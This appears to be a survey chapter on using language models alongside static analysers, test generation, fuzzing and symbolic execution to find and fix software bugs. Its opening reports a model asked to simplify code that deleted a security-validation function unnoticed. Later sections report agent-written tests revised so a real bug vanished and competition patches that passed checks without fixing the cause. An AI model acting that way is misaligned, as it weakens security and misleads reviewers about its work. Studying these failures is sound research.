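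An analyser can also miss the damage completely. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-Nano revise programs over ten rounds and rejected every change that caused a new Semgrep alert, so no program got worse by Semgrep's count. But a second model, Claude Opus 4.5, found more security problems than at the start in 20 of 96 programs (20.8%), compared with 12 (12.5%) without this check. That difference may be due to chance, but individual cases are clearer evidence that the check was not enough. In one, the model was asked to simplify some code and deleted the function `validate_user_input`. Semgrep raised no alert because none of its rules matched the remaining code.

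Chen and colleagues address this problem by listing the parts of a program that protect it, such as functions that validate input or check permissions, and rejecting any revision that removes them without an equivalent replacement. Their system combines this list with tests, Semgrep and a limit on the size of each change. It reduced the share of programs with more hidden problems to 2.1%, but it also rejected so many revisions that the model completed only 77.1% of the requested changes.

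## Using language models inside static bug finders

Developers also use static analysers to search existing projects for bugs. In the research covered here, the analyser runs the search, and a language model supplies knowledge or judgement that the analyser lacks.

A static bug finder works in four steps, and a classical analyser can get stuck at each of them:

| Step | What stops the analyser | What a model can do |
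|---|---|---|
| Find the relevant functions and values | Its lists omit many library functions | Label functions from their names and documentation |
| Build the context | It cannot follow some loops and callbacks, or code without source | Summarise what a function does |
| Apply the rule | Nobody has written a rule for this bug | Write the rule |
| Filter the alerts | Many reported paths can never run | Judge each alert |

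### Labelling sources and sinks

Taint analysis finds a flow only if someone has listed both its source and its sink. Li, Dutta and Naik (2024), in *IRIS*, describe a system that has a model write these lists for each project. Their main example is a vulnerability in cron-utils, a Java library for handling schedules:

```
isValid(value)                                    source: a user controls value
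  → parse(value) fails
  → the program puts value into an error message
  → buildConstraintViolationWithTemplate(message)  sink: evaluates the message
```

The last function treats its argument as an expression to evaluate, so an attacker can hide a shell command in a schedule. CodeQL has hand-written lists for more than 360 Java library modules, but it missed this vulnerability because its lists did not cover the flow. IRIS found it as follows:

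1. CodeQL extracts the candidates: library functions that the project calls, and parameters of the project's own public functions. To limit their number, IRIS keeps only public functions that a unit test calls directly.
2. The model receives the candidates in batches, with a description of the weakness. It labels `value` as a source and the first argument of `buildConstraintViolationWithTemplate` as a sink.
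3. IRIS converts the labels into CodeQL's format, and CodeQL searches the project for paths from any source to any sink. In cron-utils it found eight.
4. The model receives the code along each path and has to write an explanation before its verdict. It rejected five of the eight paths and kept the real one.

CodeQL traces data through the library's 13,000 lines, so the model only has to answer short questions about single functions and paths.

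The test set contained 120 known vulnerabilities, each in a different Java project, with an average of 300,000 lines per project. CodeQL alone found 27 and IRIS with GPT-4 found 55. In an average project, 84.8% of IRIS's paths and 90.0% of CodeQL's did not pass through the code that developers later fixed, so the study counted them as false positives. This overstates the number of false positives, because a path may lead to a different vulnerability that nobody has reported. The researchers examined 50 of IRIS's alerts by hand and judged that 27 exposed a possible attack surface, which is weaker evidence than a working attack. IRIS also found four previously unknown vulnerabilities across the current versions of 30 projects.

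IRIS's gain over CodeQL depended on having GPT-4 label both sources and sinks. With GPT-4's sources and CodeQL's sinks, IRIS found 36 vulnerabilities. With CodeQL's sources and GPT-4's sinks it found 24, fewer than CodeQL alone, because IRIS replaces CodeQL's lists with the model's labels and so loses whatever the model overlooks. Small models' labels were almost as useful as GPT-4's, but the models were poor at filtering. DeepSeekCoder 7B found 52 vulnerabilities, but 95.4% of its paths did not pass through the fixed code. The *IRIS* project added support for seven more classes of weakness in July 2025.

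### Settling cases that symbolic execution could not finish

Other systems use the model to work out what a function does. UBITect, a classical tool, searches the Linux kernel for variables used before they have a value. A fast first stage flags about 140,000 possible bugs, nearly all of them false alarms. Symbolic execution then checks which can happen, but about 40% of the cases exceed its limit of ten minutes or 2 GB of memory. UBITect discards these, along with any real bugs among them. *Enhancing Static Analysis for Practical Bug Detection* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2024) presents LLift, which has GPT-4 examine the discarded cases.

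One discarded case reads the four numbers of an internet address:

```c
if (sscanf(str, "%u.%u.%u.%u%n", &a, &b, &c, &d, &n) >= 4) {
    /* use a, b, c and d */
}
```

`sscanf` stops at the first part of the text that does not fit, so it may leave some variables unset. Symbolic execution has to follow the nested loops inside it, and the number of paths explodes. LLift asks the model three questions:

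1. Which function sets the variables? Here it is `sscanf`.
2. What must be true after that call for the program to reach the use? The result must be at least 4.
3. If that is true, which variables has the function certainly set? If the result is at least 4, it has set `a`, `b`, `c` and `d`, so the alert is false.

The second answer lets the model ignore every path on which `sscanf` returns less than 4. The model can also request the code of other functions, and it reviews its own answers. LLift dismisses an alert only if the model concludes that the function *must* set the variable, not just that it *may*.

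In 1,000 randomly chosen undecided cases, LLift reported 26 bugs, and manual inspection confirmed 13. The kernel's developers acknowledged four as real and considered the others theoretical, because triggering them would require a rare hardware error. The researchers checked every result for the first 300 cases and found no missed bugs, though only five of those cases were real bugs. UBITect alone could only have reported all 300, with about 2% correct, or none. LLift also identified all 52 bugs that UBITect had confirmed earlier. Each case cost $0.43.

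The three questions matter a great deal. On a set of 40 cases with 13 real bugs, GPT-4 found two of the bugs when simply asked to check the code, while the full procedure found all 13, with two false alarms. The comparison is biased towards the full procedure, because LLift had already found those 13 bugs.

### Alternating between the analyser and the model

IRIS and LLift query the model at fixed points. Chapman, Rubio-González and Thakur (2025), in *Interleaving static analysis and LLM prompting with applications to error specification inference*, alternate between static analysis and prompting the model. They infer which values each function in a C program returns when an error occurs. C has no standard way to signal an error, so one function may return −1 and another 0. An analyser can use these values to find callers that don't check for them.

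Suppose a program contains this function, and the analyser has no source code for `lib_open`:

```c
int save(char *path) {
    int fd = lib_open(path);
    if (fd < 0) return -2;
    /* write the file */
    return 0;
}
```

The analyser cannot determine whether a negative `fd` is an error, so it sends the model a query that includes what it has already inferred about the program. If the answer is that `lib_open` returns a negative number on failure, the analyser can infer that `save` returns −2 on failure and then analyse the functions that call `save`. It can include what it infers about them in the next query. Chapman and colleagues added this exchange to EESI, the leading analyser for the task.

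One correct answer can resolve a whole chain of functions, but a wrong one also propagates along the chain. If `lib_open` returned 0 on failure, contrary to the model's answer, the analyser would draw false conclusions about `save` and its callers and include them in later queries to the model.

### Turning old fixes into new checkers

When developers fix a bug, the same mistake often remains elsewhere in the project. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *KNighter*, use a model to turn a fix into a checker that searches for the others. One fix in the Linux kernel added the two lines in the middle of this simplified fragment:

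```c
p = devm_kzalloc(dev, size, GFP_KERNEL);
if (!p)
    return -ENOMEM;
p->host = host;
```

Like `malloc`, `devm_kzalloc` can fail and return a null pointer. Developers had fixed missing null checks on its result at least six times, but the kernel's specialised analyser, Smatch, did not treat the function as one that could fail. KNighter uses the model to describe the mistake, plan a checker and write it for the Clang Static Analyzer, an open-source tool that follows separate paths through C code. The checker marks each pointer from `devm_kzalloc` as unchecked, removes the mark after a null test, and raises an alert if the program uses a pointer that is still marked.

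KNighter then tests the checker on the files before and after the fix. The checker must raise more alerts on the old version than on the new one, and fewer than 50 on the new one. If it passes, KNighter runs it on the whole kernel, and a model reviews a sample of five alerts. KNighter revises checkers that raise too many false alarms. For example, an early version of one checker did not recognise `if (unlikely(!pmx))` as a null test, because the kernel's `unlikely` marker surrounds the condition. A revised checker must no longer raise the false alarm and must still distinguish the old code from the new.

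From 61 fixes covering ten types of bug, the model o3-mini produced 39 checkers that passed the first test, 37 of which also passed the second. Processing each fix cost about $0.24. The three examples used in the prompts also took about 40 hours of expert work. Sixteen of the 37 checkers reported nothing. The other 21 produced 90 alerts that a model classified as bugs, and manual review found that 61 were real bugs and 29 (32.2%) were false positives. In 18 of the false positives, the checker failed to track a condition, such as an earlier test of the same pointer. KNighter did worst on buffer overflows and on bugs where a program uses memory after releasing it.

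With 100 further fixes for null pointers, the checkers found 92 previously unknown bugs in the kernel, which were 4.3 years old on average. Developers confirmed 77 and fixed 57. `devm_kzalloc` alone appears more than 7,000 times in the kernel, so having a model read every use would be expensive and would have to be repeated as the code changed. A finished checker runs on an ordinary processor, and developers can read and correct it.

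### Writing checks from a description

A team that wants to enforce its own rule may have no earlier fix to learn from. In *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks*, Fakorede, Siddique and colleagues (2026) gave models only the English descriptions of 113 checks from Android Lint, the standard analyser for Android apps, and tested whether the models could implement them. One check warns that a fixed seed makes a random number generator predictable. The model has to write code that finds calls to `setSeed`, confirms that they belong to Java's `SecureRandom` class, and determines whether the seed is a constant.

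A check counted as working if it passed the original check's tests, and the models could not read those tests. The repair loop in the third column gave the model compiler errors and the messages from failed tests. The last column adds passages from Lint's documentation. Every setting allowed five calls to the model.

| Model | Description only | With repair loop | With repair loop and documentation |
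|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 31.9% | 50.4% | 56.6% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 38.1% | 49.6% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.8% | 66.4% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.1% | 80.5% | 85.0% |

Each working check in the last column cost between $0.12 and $0.26. A developer who has only a description would get less from the loop, because someone has to write the tests that produce the messages. The original checks are public, so they may be in the models' training data.

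Documentation mainly helped the models write checks that compiled, by supplying the names of Lint's functions. It did not make the compiled checks more likely to pass. Of the 441 checks that compiled but never passed, 87% missed code they should have flagged, and almost half flagged nothing. The tests may miss some false alarms, because they check for them only on the clean examples they include. Missed bugs are harder for a team to notice than false alarms, because a broken check that never raises an alert gives the same result as a working check on a project that follows the rule.

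Models can also write queries for CodeQL, whose query language can describe complex flows through a program. *Less Is More* (2026) contrasts IRIS, which restricts the model to labels, with QLCoder, in which an agent writes the whole query. QLCoder's developers found that the agent did worse when it could compile and run queries without restriction, because it overused the tools. *ARQ* (2026) starts from an existing query for C or C++ and has an agent write small test programs. Compiler tools that detect memory errors at run time confirm which programs are faulty, which provides a check on the revised query that doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

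### Filtering false positives

Most alerts from an industrial analyser are false, but developers still have to review them. At Tencent, a large Chinese technology company, this takes 10 to 20 minutes per alert over two rounds of review. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, tested whether language models could take over some of this work. They collected 433 alerts from the company's advertising software, of which reviewers had judged 328 false and 105 real. The alerts concerned null pointers, out-of-bounds array access, and division by zero.

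The simplest method gave the model the alert and asked whether it was a real bug. The best method, LLM4PFA, by some of the same researchers, uses static analysis to extract the conditions along the reported path. An agent then works out whether they can all hold at once. For instance, if a function divides by `n` only after testing that `n > 0`, no execution can reach the division with `n` equal to 0. The table compares the two methods, and its cost and time figures are for LLM4PFA.

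| Model | False positives removed, plain prompt | Real bugs lost, plain prompt | False positives removed, LLM4PFA | Real bugs lost, LLM4PFA | Cost per alert | Time per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45% | 34% | 98% | 25% | $0.020 | 12.6 s |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26% | 17% | 94% | 12% | $0.120 | 16.7 s |
| Qwen3-Coder | 52% | 38% | 98% | 21% | $0.0056 | 16.1 s |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29% | 16% | 95% | 14% | $0.0025 | 58.3 s |

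The combination that dismissed the fewest real bugs still dismissed about 13 of the 105, and GPT-4o dismissed about 26. The company expects a filter to keep at least 90% of real bugs, which LLM4PFA did not achieve with any model. Du and colleagues therefore suggest replacing only one of the two rounds of human review. The models' explanations, even when partly wrong, also cut review time per alert from about 10 minutes to 3.

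The alerts that every method misjudged came from functions about 96 lines longer than average, with 21 more conditions. The study also excluded alerts that reviewers could not resolve or that had some code missing, so the rates may be worse in daily use. All four models are now old, and newer ones probably lose fewer bugs. *With a Little Help from My LLM Friends* (2025), which tested models on Semgrep's alerts for Java, found that some made the results less accurate than Semgrep's alone, but each new model did better.

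### How a wrong answer breaks a guarantee

Losing a few real bugs may be acceptable if the analyser already misses some, as most bug finders do, but it matters more if the analyser is sound. A sound analyser raises an alert everywhere the program can have the kind of error it checks for, so a project without alerts has no errors of that kind. If a language model dismisses some of the alerts, this guarantee holds only if every dismissed alert is a false alarm.

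Suppose a sound analyser reports that `average` may divide by zero because its list may be empty. A language model reads three callers, concludes that they never pass an empty list, and dismisses the alert. If a fourth caller passes one, the program can still crash, but the tool no longer warns about it. Even if such mistakes are rare, the tool can't guarantee that it reports every possible division by zero, because the user cannot tell which dismissals are wrong.

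A model's mistake does less damage if it can only add alerts. When a model adds a false source or sink to an analyser's existing lists, the user gets some useless alerts but loses none of the old ones. IRIS lacks this protection because it replaces CodeQL's lists instead of adding to them. A false claim that a function makes untrusted input safe would be more dangerous, because the analyser would then discard every path through that function. IRIS does not ask the model for such claims.

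LLift uses the model only on cases that UBITect would otherwise have discarded, so a wrong answer cannot hide a bug that symbolic execution has confirmed. Keeping every uncertain alert also reduces the risk of missing bugs, although a confident wrong answer can still hide one. A tool can also rank alerts by the model's verdict instead of deleting them, so a reviewer with enough time still reaches them all.

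Independently checking the model's answer is the strongest protection against its mistakes. KNighter does this by testing each checker on the old and new code, but that test covers only one example of the bug. A crashing input can confirm that a single alert is a real bug. Proving that an alert is false is harder because it requires showing that no input can trigger the error. If the model supplies a reason that a solver or proof checker can verify, the tool can delete the alert without trusting the model.

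### Flaws that no pattern describes

All these systems still need a rule that an analyser can apply. Some vulnerabilities break no such rule, because they depend on what the program is for. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, give the example of a login function, shortened here:

```typescript
const user = await findUser(email);
if (!user) return "invcreds";
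const hashed = await hashPassword(password, user.salt);
if (user.password !== hashed) return "invcreds";
```

The login function returns the same error for an unknown address and a wrong password so that an attacker cannot find out who has an account. But it computes the slow password hash only if the account exists, so the attacker can tell the two cases apart by timing the reply. A general pattern for this flaw would have to encode that the code handles logins, that the two errors are meant to look alike, and that a difference in response time defeats that purpose.

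Their method, Creed, uses a single prompt that takes the model through four steps:

1. Identify what the code does, both line by line and as a whole. Here it returns one error for two kinds of failure.
2. Infer what the developer assumed, namely that an attacker cannot distinguish the two.
3. Judge whether the assumption is reasonable. It is, since a common error message is standard practice.
4. Work out when it would fail. It fails if one reply takes noticeably longer.

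An assumption can also fail at the third step. In a Java payment system, a function let a user cancel a payment after checking only that the user and the payment belonged to the same site. Creed judged this check inadequate because it let users cancel other people's payments.

Liu and Böhme tested Creed on 50 vulnerable functions in ten programming languages, from vulnerabilities disclosed between September 2025 and March 2026. They judged that a general pattern could in principle describe 29 of the flaws, although seven of those would need a user to name the source or sink, and that no pattern could describe the other 21 (42%). With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Creed found and correctly explained 24 of the 29 and 15 of the 21.

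It reported 310 findings for the 50 functions. Some described other real flaws, so Liu and Böhme examined the first finding for each function by hand. They judged 37 of these correct and 13 false. Ten of the false ones described a real weakness in the function that other code in the project guarded against, for instance by checking the value before calling the function.

The test left out much of the work of an audit because the model was given a function known to be vulnerable. A real project may have 10,000 functions, nearly all of them harmless. If Creed produced as many findings per function as it did in the test, developers would have about 62,000 findings to read.

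### Auditing code without a classical analyser

Creed needs no classical analyser, and neither do many of the other auditing methods of 2026. Liu and Böhme compared it with four alternatives, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Method | How it works | Known flaws found, of 50 | Findings reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creed | Infers and tests assumptions | 39 | 310 |
| LLM-Thinking | One prompt, with extended reasoning | 34 | 384 |
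| PrimeVul-CoT | One prompt, step by step | 27 | 141 |
| VulTrial | One agent reports flaws, three others debate them | 21 | 69 |
| RepoAudit | Model follows data flow for set types of bug | 1 | 8 |

VulTrial's debate removed many false findings but also real ones. When Creed replaced VulTrial's first agent, the number of known flaws found fell from 39 to 18. A model that reviews another model's findings can therefore discard real bugs, just as one that filters an analyser's alerts can.

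RepoAudit's result is weak evidence about classical analysis because the tool supports three types of memory bug in four languages, and only two of the 50 flaws were within its scope. The comparison also did not include CodeQL or a system like IRIS. It does show that a model without an analyser can find both ordinary and unusual bugs, since even LLM-Thinking found 22 of the 29 flaws that a pattern could describe.

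*vEcho* (2026) argues that a classical analyser can limit a model. In IRIS, the model checks only the paths that CodeQL reports, so it cannot assess a flow that CodeQL misses. It also has little context beyond each path and keeps no memory between paths. An agent that can explore the project freely could identify a suspicious function and look for its callers.

But the agent would then have to find all the relevant callers itself, and Claude Opus 4.8 missed many calls in Xu's tests when it could only search the text. Similarly, a tool that traces values between functions could have supplied the missing checks for the ten false findings in Creed's sample. Liu and Böhme did not test such a combination.

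The Tencent study offers the most direct evidence that program analysis still helps, because it kept the models and alerts the same. GPT-4o removed 45% of the false positives with a plain prompt and 98% with LLM4PFA, while losing fewer real bugs. Part of that gain came from showing the model more code. With LLM4SA, which supplies the functions around the alert without extracting path conditions, GPT-4o removed 84%. It lost 16% of the real bugs, compared with 25% for LLM4PFA, so for GPT-4o, adding path conditions removed more false positives but also lost more real bugs. With Claude Opus 4, adding path conditions improved both figures.

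## Combining models with tests, fuzzing and symbolic execution

Unlike a static alert, an input that makes the program fail proves that the fault is real, but each run covers only one input. Language models can help by choosing inputs, working out the correct result, and writing the code that connects a program to a testing tool.

### Code that passes static checks but fails when run

Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, measured how much exploitable code gets past two common analysers. They took 1,355 Python programs from three collections of insecure or security-sensitive code and put them through three stages:

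1. Bandit and Semgrep scanned every program. They raised no alert on 654.
2. GPT-5.4-nano read those 654 programs five times and listed the weaknesses it suspected. A suspicion counted if it came up in at least three runs, which left 394 suspicions in 235 programs.
3. A second agent, running the same model, wrote attack scripts for each suspicion and ran them in a sealed container. An attack counted as confirmed if it worked in at least three of five attempts.

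Attacks succeeded against 83 of the 654 programs (12.7%), or 95 (14.5%) with partial successes included. These were the most frequently confirmed weaknesses:

| Weakness | Suspected | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable random numbers (two categories) | 29 | 29 |
| Unlimited use of memory or computing time | 49 | 27 |
| Password hashes that are too quick to compute | 14 | 9 |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder | 35 | 7 |

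Running the program helps most with the second row. Code that allocates as much memory as a request specifies looks ordinary, and the fault appears only when a request specifies too much. Running the program adds little to the first row, where the "attack" often only had to show that the random number generator was not cryptographic. A static rule could show that too, so part of the gap comes from missing rules, not from a limit of static analysis.

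The 12.7% is a poor estimate for everyday code because 106 of the 120 confirmed weaknesses came from RedCode, a collection of deliberately risky programs. In SecurityEval, whose tasks are closer to ordinary programming, the agent confirmed only 2 of 37 suspected weaknesses. The agent also did not attack the 419 programs in which the model flagged nothing. The static scan took 77 seconds, while the other two stages took almost 29 hours and 96 million tokens, so a team would probably attack only selected code.

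### Tests guided by coverage and mutation

Two measurements can tell a model what its tests have missed. Coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute. Mutation analysis plants small faults in copies of the program, called mutants, and counts how many of them make a test fail. The version of `average` that returns `if_empty` for an empty list shows how they work together:

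1. The model writes a test that the average of `[1, 2, 3]` is 2. The test passes.
2. A coverage tool reports that no test has used an empty list. The model adds a test that `average([], if_empty=0)` returns 0, and the tests now cover both branches.
3. A mutation tool replaces `len(xs)` with `3` in a copy of the function. Both tests still pass, so the mutant survives.
4. The model receives the surviving mutant and adds a test with a list of a different length, which the mutant fails.

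Models can also write the mutants, but many of these do not compile or do not resemble real mistakes. In *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, Deng (2026) gave a model examples of real bugs from similar code and trained it on other real bugs. This raised the share of valid mutants from 42.89% to 65.6%.

Tests with high coverage or mutation scores can still have gaps. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.4, write 14,320 tests for 895 complex Java functions. Half the tests came from methods that used coverage or mutation feedback. About a fifth of all tests did not run successfully, and 15.6% of the failures involved a wrong expected result. The tests that ran tried a null value in only 34.8% of the cases where one was relevant, an empty value in 38.8% and a negative number in 23.8%. For true-or-false inputs, the average was above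 93%. The tests also covered error handling poorly, scoring 0.1 out of 1 for code that runs after an exception. Human testers also tend to concentrate on normal inputs.

How a team filters generated tests determines which bugs those tests can find. Shi and colleagues describe TestGen-LLM, an earlier system at Meta that keeps a test only if it builds, passes reliably and increases coverage. The tests it keeps can catch bugs introduced later but not bugs already in the code, because a test that exposed an existing bug would fail and the filter would discard it.

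*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes tests for each risky code change, seeking ones that fail and so might expose a fault. A failure may only mean that the developer changed the behaviour on purpose, so rules and models first sort the failures, which cut human review by 70%. An engineer then checks whether the remaining changes in behaviour were intended. Meta reports that the system has stopped severe bugs before they reached production.

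### Searching for counterexamples to a general rule

An ordinary test compares one output with one expected value. A property-based test states a rule for all valid inputs, and a tool searches for a counterexample. In Python, the usual tool is Hypothesis:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.floats(allow_nan=False, allow_infinity=False), min_size=1))
def test_average(xs):
    assert min(xs) <= average(xs) <= max(xs)
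```

The first line describes the valid inputs, here non-empty lists of ordinary numbers. Hypothesis generates 100 lists by default. A list with two copies of 10³⁰⁸ breaks the rule because `average` returns infinity. Hypothesis then reduces the failing list to a simpler one. It may also find lists where rounding puts the result just outside the range, and somebody has to decide whether that is a bug or the rule is too strict.

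Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had an agent do all of this work:

1. Read the code, its documentation and the functions that call it.
2. Propose rules that the code or its documentation claims to follow.
3. Write Hypothesis tests for those rules and run them.
4. Judge each failure. If it looks like a false alarm, revise the test and run it again.
5. Report the remaining failures with a short program that reproduces them.

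Running on Claude Opus 4.1, the agent wrote 984 bug reports on 100 Python packages. The researchers reviewed 50 and judged 56% valid and 32% worth sending to the developers. They estimated the cost at $9.93 per valid bug. The true cost is probably higher, because they drew the 50 from the 80% of reports that a model had scored highest. One report showed that NumPy could return negative samples from a distribution that has no negative values, and NumPy's developers accepted a fix. Another was about a function for the date of Easter that sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The developers replied that this was intended, because the function supports different calendars.

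Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, tried the same agent with Claude Opus 5 on ten programs, including compilers and databases. One was cronie, which runs jobs on a schedule. According to its manual, `*/2` in the weekday field means every second day from Sunday, so such a job must not run on a Monday. The agent wrote a 92-line Python model of the manual's rules, generated random schedules and compared the model's results with cronie's. For a period starting on a Sunday, cronie's listing tool wrongly included midnight on Monday.

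Most raw failures were false alarms; only nine in a sample of 30 were real. After an agent sorted the failures, the researchers read those that remained and sent the developers 180 reports. The developers confirmed 109 and rejected three, and the others were still pending. Of the confirmed bugs, 65 were new and 44 had already been reported by other people. Only 24 of the 180 reports concerned crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs. The other 156 described wrong results, which a tool can detect only if it has a rule to check.

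Traditional fuzzers found different bugs from the agent's tests. In 12 hours, the compiler fuzzer MetaMut found 23 crashes in GCC and Clang, while the agent's tests found four others. The tests concentrated on 30 features per compiler and reached 73% to 79% of MetaMut's branch coverage. Naziri and colleagues suggest combining the two, with the fuzzer supplying inputs and the model supplying rules from the documentation.

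They also found that revising a test can hide a bug. In one case, the agent reported a failure in a PyTorch function, but its final test no longer generated the kind of call that had failed, so a team that kept only the tests would lose that finding.

### Writing fuzz harnesses

A fuzzer produces bytes, but a library's functions may expect a list, an open file or a prepared object. A harness is a short program that turns the bytes into a valid call:

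```python
def test_one_input(data):
    xs = parse_numbers(data)
    average(xs)
```

Writing harnesses takes knowledge of each library, so many functions have none. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, uses models to fill the gaps:

1. Coverage data shows which functions the existing harnesses do not reach.
2. The model receives a function's signature and examples of its use, and writes a harness.
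3. The compiler's errors go back to the model until the harness builds.
4. The fuzzer runs the harness briefly. An immediate crash often means that the harness misuses the library, so the model revises it.
5. The fuzzer runs a working harness for longer, and the model helps to separate real bugs from remaining misuse.

In *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024), Google reported that this work had found 26 new vulnerabilities and covered over 370,000 more lines of code across 272 projects. One vulnerability, in the encryption library OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades. Google said the existing human-written harnesses would not have found it.

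### Replacing or guiding the constraint solver

The solvers behind symbolic execution are good at comparisons and arithmetic but struggle with compression, encryption and long loops. Suppose a program decompresses a file before it calculates an average:

```python
def load_average(data):
    text = zlib.decompress(data)
    return average(parse_numbers(text))
```

If an empty text gives an empty list, the crash in `average` is still there, but to reach it the solver would have to reason backwards through the decompression code. A model can simply write `zlib.compress(b"")`. A combined system could work like this:

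1. Run the program on an ordinary file and record the condition at each branch. Symbolic execution that starts from real runs is called concolic execution.
2. Reverse one condition and ask the solver for an input that satisfies it.
3. If the solver does not finish, give the model the code and the condition, and ask for a script that produces such an input.
4. Run the program on the result. If it does not reach the branch, show the model how far it got.

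Nobody has to trust an input that a model generates, because running the program on it shows whether it works. But a model, unlike a solver, cannot prove that no working input exists.

Models can also supply the expected behaviour. Wang and colleagues describe HYPERION, which checks blockchain applications. It uses a model to interpret an application's public description and symbolic execution to determine what the code does, then reports where the code differs from the description.

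Much of the evidence on models as a substitute for solvers comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Four of the seven finalists used models to write inputs for branches that their fuzzers could not pass. These systems got past regular expressions, URL encoding and zlib compression. Every team missed two bugs planted in the data-transfer tool curl, one of which lay behind AES encryption combined with another encoding. Models made mistakes in such chains of calculations, where a single mistake makes the input fail.

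### The AI Cyber Challenge

The final in August 2025 was the largest controlled trial of systems that combine models with program analysis. The systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on versions of open-source C and Java projects in which the organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities. A system could prove a vulnerability with an input that triggered it, submit a patch, or judge an analyser's alert. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on models.

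Together, the teams found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Patches took 45 minutes on average. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% and patched 25%. The systems also found real vulnerabilities. DARPA initially counted 18, with 11 patches. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026), an analysis by members of the winning team, other finalists and the organisers, reports 25 in ten projects, 12 of them patched.

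DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives an average cost of about $152 per task. It counts any success as a task, whether a proof, a patch, a correct judgement of an alert, or a bundle that links them, so the figure is not the cost of finding and fixing a bug. It puts total spending at $359,000, including $82,000 on models. The later analysis implies only about 430 correct submissions without duplicates, or more than $800 each. DARPA may have counted duplicates, since one team submitted over 1,200 proofs of a single vulnerability.

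The table shows how much the teams differed. The number of patches excludes duplicates.

| Team | Score | Patches submitted | Correct patches | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 37 | 83.8% | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 24 | 79.2% | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 63 | 31.7% | $31,800 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 60 | 23.3% | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 11 | 100% | $57,800 |
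| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 4 | 75.0% | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 3 | 33.3% | $7,800 |

The analysts ran ordinary parallel fuzzing, without a language model, under ideal conditions and found 34 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities. Fuzzing found 30 of 40 in C but only 4 of 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow a strict format such as XML. The finalists found 22 of the 29 that fuzzing missed. In 15 of these 22 cases, the task was to check a recent change to the code, so the model could read the change and write an input aimed at it.

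*ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's description of its system, traces the competition back to DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, whose entrants relied on fuzzing and symbolic execution. Team Atlanta kept both and was the only finalist to use concolic execution. It also used CodeQL to suggest suspicious code, debuggers to show its agents what happened during a run, and eight different patching agents. Trail of Bits followed fixed procedures and used models only where older tools fell short. Every team ran several fuzzers in parallel. The analysts did not test the systems with individual parts removed, so nobody knows how much each part contributed.

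Reliability decided much of the ranking. One project, the network analyser Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space once built, which probably crashed the systems of Trail of Bits and Theori. The analysts estimate that a system using only the basic techniques would have finished in the top three if it had kept running.

Automatic checks also accepted many bad patches. The analysts gave two plain agents, Claude Code and a minimal one built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the crashing inputs for each planted vulnerability. Human experts judged 38% of Claude Code's patches and 46% of the other agent's to be wrong, even among those that built, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests. One patch stopped a crash in an image library but got the colours wrong at the edges. Others capped an endless loop without fixing its cause. For the two highest-scoring teams, 16% and 21% of submitted patches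 were incorrect. The more accurate teams tested each patch against several crashing inputs, fuzzed the patched program again, or had a model review the patch.

These results come from 2025 models. The analysts cite striking results from Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, in finding and repairing bugs, and Livshits notes that models now find unknown vulnerabilities even in heavily fuzzed code. The analysts expect stronger models to allow simpler systems but still recommend combining models with classical tools, because models invent things and give different answers from run to run. Cost is another obstacle to everyday use. The competition systems spent hundreds of dollars per challenge on clusters of machines, which few volunteer projects can afford.

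### Translating C to Rust

In most testing, somebody has to work out the correct output for each test. When a team translates a program into another language, it can get that output by running the original program. Many teams want to move from C to Rust, whose compiler rules out most memory errors in code not marked `unsafe`. DARPA has funded research on automating this translation since 2024.

Take this C function, which rounds the average to a whole number:

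```c
int average(const int *xs, int n) {
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) sum += xs[i];
    return sum / n;
}
```

A model might translate it as follows:

```rust
fn average(xs: &[i32]) -> i32 {
    let sum: i32 = xs.iter().sum();
    sum / xs.len() as i32
}
```

Differential testing runs both versions on the same inputs and compares the results:

1. The Rust compiler checks the translation, and its errors go back to the model.
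2. A fuzzer generates lists and passes each one to both functions.
3. If the outputs differ, the model receives the list and both results, and revises the translation.
4. If no difference appears within the time limit, the translation passes.

For `[1, 2, 4]`, the C averaging function and its Rust translation both return 2. For two copies of 2,000,000,000, the sum is too large for the variable. The C standard does not define the result, but a typical build returns −147,483,648. The Rust version stops with an error in a debug build and by default returns the same wrong number in an optimised one. A tool that always takes the C output as correct would count the error as a translation fault.

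*Towards Translating Real-World Code with LLMs* (Eniser, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used this method to check Rust translations of C and Go code from open-source projects. The best of five models, all now old, produced a passing translation for 47% of the code samples.

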